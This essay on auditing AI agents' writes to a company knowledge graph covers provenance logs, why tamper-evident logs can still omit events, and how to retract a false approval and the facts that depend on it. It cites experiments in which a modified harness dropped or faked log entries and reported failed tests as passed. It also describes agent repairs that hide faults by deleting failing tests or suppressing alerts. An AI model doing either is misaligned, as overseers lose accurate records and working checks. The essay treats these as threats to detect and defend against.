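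| Rules in force | The versions of the procedure, the invariant and the access list | Did the rules allow the write at that time? |
| Decision | Accepted, with the result of each check | Which checks did the write pass? |
| Approver | Nobody for a dependency, a named engineer for a library approval | Who takes responsibility? |

The log should keep copies of what an agent reads because sources change. *Proof of Execution* (Rhodes and Kang, 2026) discusses an agent that looks up a share price. An auditor who repeats the lookup later may get a different price, so nobody can replay the agent's work unless the log contains the original response. Rhodes and Kang work for AlphaBitCore, which built a prototype of such a log.

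Some writes need less logging. The record-dependency procedure is an ordinary program, so an auditor can rerun it from the build file and the approvals as they stood at the time. The agent's instructions and the material it read explain only why it called the procedure. But link-bulletin uses a model to match a security bulletin to a library, so an auditor can't reconstruct its writes without the model's answer.

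Rerunning the model is a poor substitute for saving its answer, because models usually choose their words partly at random. In *Keep Your Receipts*, Choudhary (2026) built a knowledge graph twice from the same 300 medical abstracts with the same Claude model. The two graphs differed in 29,475 items. Most were facts that a program had inferred from the model's output, and this inference multiplied the differences in what the model extracted. Leaving out 61 retracted papers changed only 6,248 items, so an auditor who compared two fresh builds couldn't tell the effect of the retractions from ordinary variation between runs.

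### Replaying decisions in Quipu

A write gate's decisions are easier to reproduce than a model's output because the gate is fixed code. Brown tested this in Quipu, which saves a signed record of every acceptance and refusal and keeps old versions of its rules. Partway through the Census test, the script changed one policy. Brown then replayed all 56 decisions.

All 50 accepted writes were accepted again when checked against the rules and data in force at the time, but all 50 would have failed under the changed policy. An auditor with only the latest rules would have concluded that the gate had let through 50 bad writes.

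The six refusals were harder to check because Quipu records each refusal but discards the refused facts. Brown could confirm which rules had applied but couldn't rerun the decisions. The company could recheck refusals if it also saved the rejected proposals where working agents can't access them.

Brown also audited five decisions made by a real tool, Yupana, which checks edits to code before they take effect. The audit found two violations and six gaps in the evidence. Yupana had been enforcing a local rule about how much of the code one edit could affect, but nobody had added that rule to the written policy. An auditor could have seen that Yupana rejected an edit without finding the rule behind the rejection. Brown proposes adding such a rule to the policy or no longer enforcing it.

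A company's logs may also lack the information an audit needs. Brown tested ways of detecting this on 64 sets of records from Quipu, 56 of which he had deliberately damaged so that they no longer answered some question about a decision, such as who had authorised it. A check that looked only for the presence of a log accepted all 64, so it was wrong in 87.5% of cases. Requiring three kinds of record to be present reduced the error rate to 75%. A program that read the contents made no mistakes, but Brown had designed both the program and the damage, so it may not do as well on other systems.

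The exercise exposed two faults in Quipu, both of which Brown fixed. Its signatures hadn't covered the writer's identity, and its records of refusals hadn't named the writer.

### Why a log can verify and still be incomplete

A system can make tampering visible by including in each log entry a hash of the previous entry. If somebody changes an old entry, its hash no longer matches the one stored in the next entry. Signatures show who wrote each entry. Neither method can reveal an event that the writer never logged.

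*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives the example of an agent that sends email for a firm. The agent's log lists three external emails with attachments, and all its signatures and hashes are correct. The firm's mail gateway shows four such emails from the agent's account. The agent may have sent the fourth outside its logged path, the log may have dropped an entry, or a person may have used the account.

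Zhao gives a short proof of this. Two histories can be identical except that in one the agent also sent a forbidden email and didn't log it. The agent's log is the same in both, so no test that reads only this log can tell them apart, and therefore none can establish that the agent followed the rule.

Zhao cites an experiment that demonstrates the problem. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) modified aider's harness, the software that runs the coding agent and writes its log. In 14 runs the harness left the model's reply out of the log, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. The harness's own hash chain passed every check in all 28 runs. A separate program had logged the messages between the harness and the model, and comparing the two logs exposed all 28 falsifications.

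That was an easy test because the researchers knew what they had falsified. In a harder test, they fixed the rules for comparing logs before the runs. The comparison found 64 of 66 alterations and flagged no fabricated content in 84 unaltered records.

Logs also lose information when nobody intends to deceive. SWE-agent, another widely used harness, accepts only one tool call per reply. When a model requested several at once, it rejected the reply and logged neither the reply nor the rejection. For this and one similar reason, 19 of 28 records in one set of runs lacked tool calls the model had made. Dai and colleagues examined 16 agent frameworks and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the framework.

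Careful reading doesn't make up for this. One model flagged 49% of altered records and 5% of unaltered ones. Panels of three people flagged 37% and 10%.

In the company graph, the database can keep the independent record of writes. If it enforces E1, every change to constrained data has to pass through it, so an agent can't keep a change out of that record. The company should still compare the database's log with the agent's. A write that appears only in the database's log may mean the agent's log is missing an entry, and a write that appears only in the agent's log may never have happened.

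The database can't record which web pages the agent read. To log this, the company would need a program between the harness and the model that the harness can't bypass. Even this program would record only the messages between them, which could be false. When Dai and colleagues made a harness report to the model, and write in the harness's own log, that failed tests had passed, the record of messages contained the same false result. A log of the processes on the computer showed that the tests had failed.

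Zhao recommends that a company settle four things before an audit: the policy and its version, the actions and dates it covers, the records and who writes them, and how to answer the audit question from those records. "Security approves every library" is too vague. A better claim is that each approvedFor triple added in March matches a decision that a security engineer signed before the write, according to the security team's own records. If the team's records for the period are complete, one approval without a match would disprove the claim. Confirming it requires an independent record of every approval.

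Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically, from December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. As Zhao notes, it doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim. Logging everything an agent reads may also copy passwords and personal data, so Zhao suggests that the independent record keep only what the audit needs and that the company limit who can read it and for how long.

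### Procedures that start from an invalid state

Once an audit finds a bad write, somebody has to repair the data, but the nine rules barely cover how to do so. C2 doesn't help because it applies only to procedures that start from valid data.

One of the 1987 workshop groups observed that data could become invalid for any number of reasons and concluded that the model might need "correcting" transformation procedures. It distinguished data that fail a check from data that pass every check despite an error. Whether procedures could be reversed remained open.

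A false approval is an error of the second kind. Suppose an attacker steals a security engineer's credentials and uses record-approval to approve fastpay. The graph satisfies the invariant, and nobody notices until the security team compares the graph with its own decisions a week later.

The withdraw-approval procedure won't run, because billing-api uses fastpay in production and withdrawing the approval would break the invariant. The false approval would therefore stay in place. The company needs a separate repair procedure, and whoever certifies it has to specify which invalid states the procedure accepts and confirm that it always leaves the data valid.

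### Retracting a false approval of fastpay

By the time the security team discovers the problem, two agents have read the approval and written five more facts. Dana's coding agent wrote the first two, and an agent working on refunds-api wrote the other three.

| Fact | What supports it | What happens after the retraction |
|---|---|---|
| 1. (billing-api, dependsOn, fastpay) | The build file | It stays, but billing-api now uses an unapproved library |
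| 2. A note that fastpay times out after 30 seconds | A test run | It stays |
| 3. A note that fastpay can handle refunds | The library's documentation, or the text of the approval | It stays because the documentation is enough |
| 4. A note that new payment services should use fastpay because security has approved it | The approval | The company withdraws it |
| 5. A note that billing-api uses only approved libraries | The build file and the approval together | The company withdraws it and runs the search again |

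To find these facts, the company first needs to know which sessions read the approval. C4 requires logs only for procedures that change data, so the company should log reads as well.

Not everything an agent writes after reading the approval depends on it. The note about timeouts, for example, came from the same session but rests on a test. In *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) therefore follow recorded links from a faulty memory to whatever used it, rather than treating all later work as contaminated.

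Choudhary gives a precise rule for deciding what survives. Each fact f has a list of sets of evidence, S₁, S₂, ..., Sₘ, and each set is supposed to be enough on its own. If D is the evidence the company has retracted, then:

f survives if at least one Sᵢ has nothing in common with D

Here D contains only the approval. The third fact has two sets, {documentation} and {approval}, and is still supported by the first. The fifth has only one set, {build file, approval}, so it loses its support without the approval.

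Deleting only the false approval would leave the fourth and fifth facts in place, and a later agent couldn't tell where they came from. In Choudhary's medical graph, 32.2% of searches returned something that no longer had enough support after the 61 retractions. Deleting only the facts taken directly from the retracted papers lowered this to 28.0%. Applying the rule above to everything in the graph lowered it to 0.8%.

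Losing support doesn't make a fact false. *REMM* (2026), which describes a memory system for robots, makes the same distinction. If a robot learns that a cup is no longer in a bowl, it can't conclude where the cup is now. Likewise, the retraction doesn't show that fastpay is unsafe, and the security team might still approve it after a proper review.

The facts therefore need more than two labels. *A State Change Is Local, Its Consequences Are Not* (2026) uses five labels: current, stale, uncertain, historical and needs-recompute. The fourth fact would become stale and the fifth would need recomputing. The design also links facts to pending actions that depend on them, so the company could stop a planned release of refunds-api that relied on the approval.

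### How far to trust recorded support

This method needs an accurate list of evidence. For the dependency, record-dependency already records which line of the build file it read, but the company has to rely on what the agent reported when it wrote the notes.

Choudhary tested such reports by removing the retracted evidence and asking the model five times whether it would still reach the same conclusion. When the model had merged two names for one thing, its report matched these answers in 68% of cases after the real retractions and 85% in a second test. For summaries, the figures were 33% and 36%. Nearly all the errors involved keeping text that had lost its support. Each summary contained several sentences but had a single list of evidence, so evidence for one sentence could cause the whole summary to be kept. When Choudhary asked for a separate list for each sentence, agreement rose to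 100% and 88%.

The company should therefore ask agents to write notes as short claims, each with its own evidence. But the test is limited because a model might reach the same conclusion from what it learned in training, even if none of the remaining sources supports it.

Links can also be missing. In *MemTX*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a system that automatically repairs everything derived from a retracted memory, but they acknowledge that it cannot repair a derivation nobody recorded. An agent would create an unrecorded derivation if it paraphrased the approval without citing it.

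A narrow repair may leave problems behind even when the links are good. On 150 test cases, the method by Wang and colleagues restored the right answer in 85.3%, compared with 77.3% when a language model decided what to repair. But the original failure came back in 26.6% of cases with their method and 12.1% with the language model. The language model method redid more of the work, so it used more compute but left fewer traces of the fault.

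### Compensating writes in Mnemosyne

Accountants correct a mistaken entry by adding another that cancels it, so the books show both the mistake and the correction. Chang and Geng (2026), in *Mnemosyne*, built a similar system. It keeps an append-only log of every accepted change and calculates the current state from the changes still in effect. A cancelled approval would disappear from the current state that agents read but remain in the log for auditors.

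Mnemosyne treats every repair as a proposal, whoever made it, and checks it against the same rules as any other write.

The first rejects a cancellation that would leave other facts depending on something no longer in effect. The company couldn't cancel fastpay's approval until it had dealt with billing-api and the two unsupported notes. This keeps the graph consistent, but replacing a payment library may take weeks, during which other agents could keep relying on the false approval. MemTX offers a way to avoid this by rejecting new writes that derive from anything with a pending retraction.

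The company could also change its invariant so that a production service must use only libraries that are either approved or covered by a temporary exception with a named owner and a deadline. The repair procedure would then cancel the approval and add the exception for billing-api in one transaction. Only the security team should be able to run this procedure, because an agent that could grant exceptions could bypass the approval requirement.

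The second rule stops a repair from removing evidence of a problem until a check confirms that the problem is gone. Without this rule, an agent asked to fix the breach might delete (billing-api, dependsOn, fastpay). The search for unapproved libraries would then find nothing, even though billing-api was still sending payments through fastpay.

In one test, Chang and Geng submitted 20 repairs that hid a problem, for example by deleting a failing test or suppressing an alert. Two simpler systems without the rule accepted all 20. Mnemosyne rejected all 20 and accepted the eight genuine repairs. Chang and Geng had chosen the comparison systems to be permissive, so the result mainly confirms that the rule works as intended. They also collected 40 proposals from four sets of live language model outputs, produced after something had gone wrong partway through a task. Mnemosyne accepted 24 and rejected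 16.

### What the company can't recall

Repairing the graph doesn't undo what agents and services did while it was wrong. Customers' payments went through fastpay for a week, and if the library leaked card numbers, correcting the graph won't make them secret again.

MemTX, by Li and colleagues, sorts actions into reversible and irreversible ones. After a retraction, it marks the reversible actions for compensation and logs the others as effects that have escaped. People can at least use the log to find what they need to deal with by other means, such as warning customers. But MemTX assigns each tool to one group in advance, and some actions can become irreversible over time. For example, a company can cancel a refund in the first few minutes but not after the bank has paid it.

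Delaying an action is easier than reversing it. Mnemosyne holds messages to outside systems in an outbox until the related change has committed. This would stop an agent from acting on a write that the gate refused. The outbox wouldn't have helped with fastpay, because the false approval committed normally. For actions that are hard to reverse, the company could add a waiting period or have the procedure check the approval against the security team's own records just before acting.

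Agents that are still running may have the false approval in their context, and changing the graph doesn't remove it from there. The company can use its log of reads to find those agents' sessions and restart them. It should also look for copies that agents put elsewhere, such as in code comments, local notes files and messages to people, because a later agent could read one and write the false claim back into the graph as a new note.
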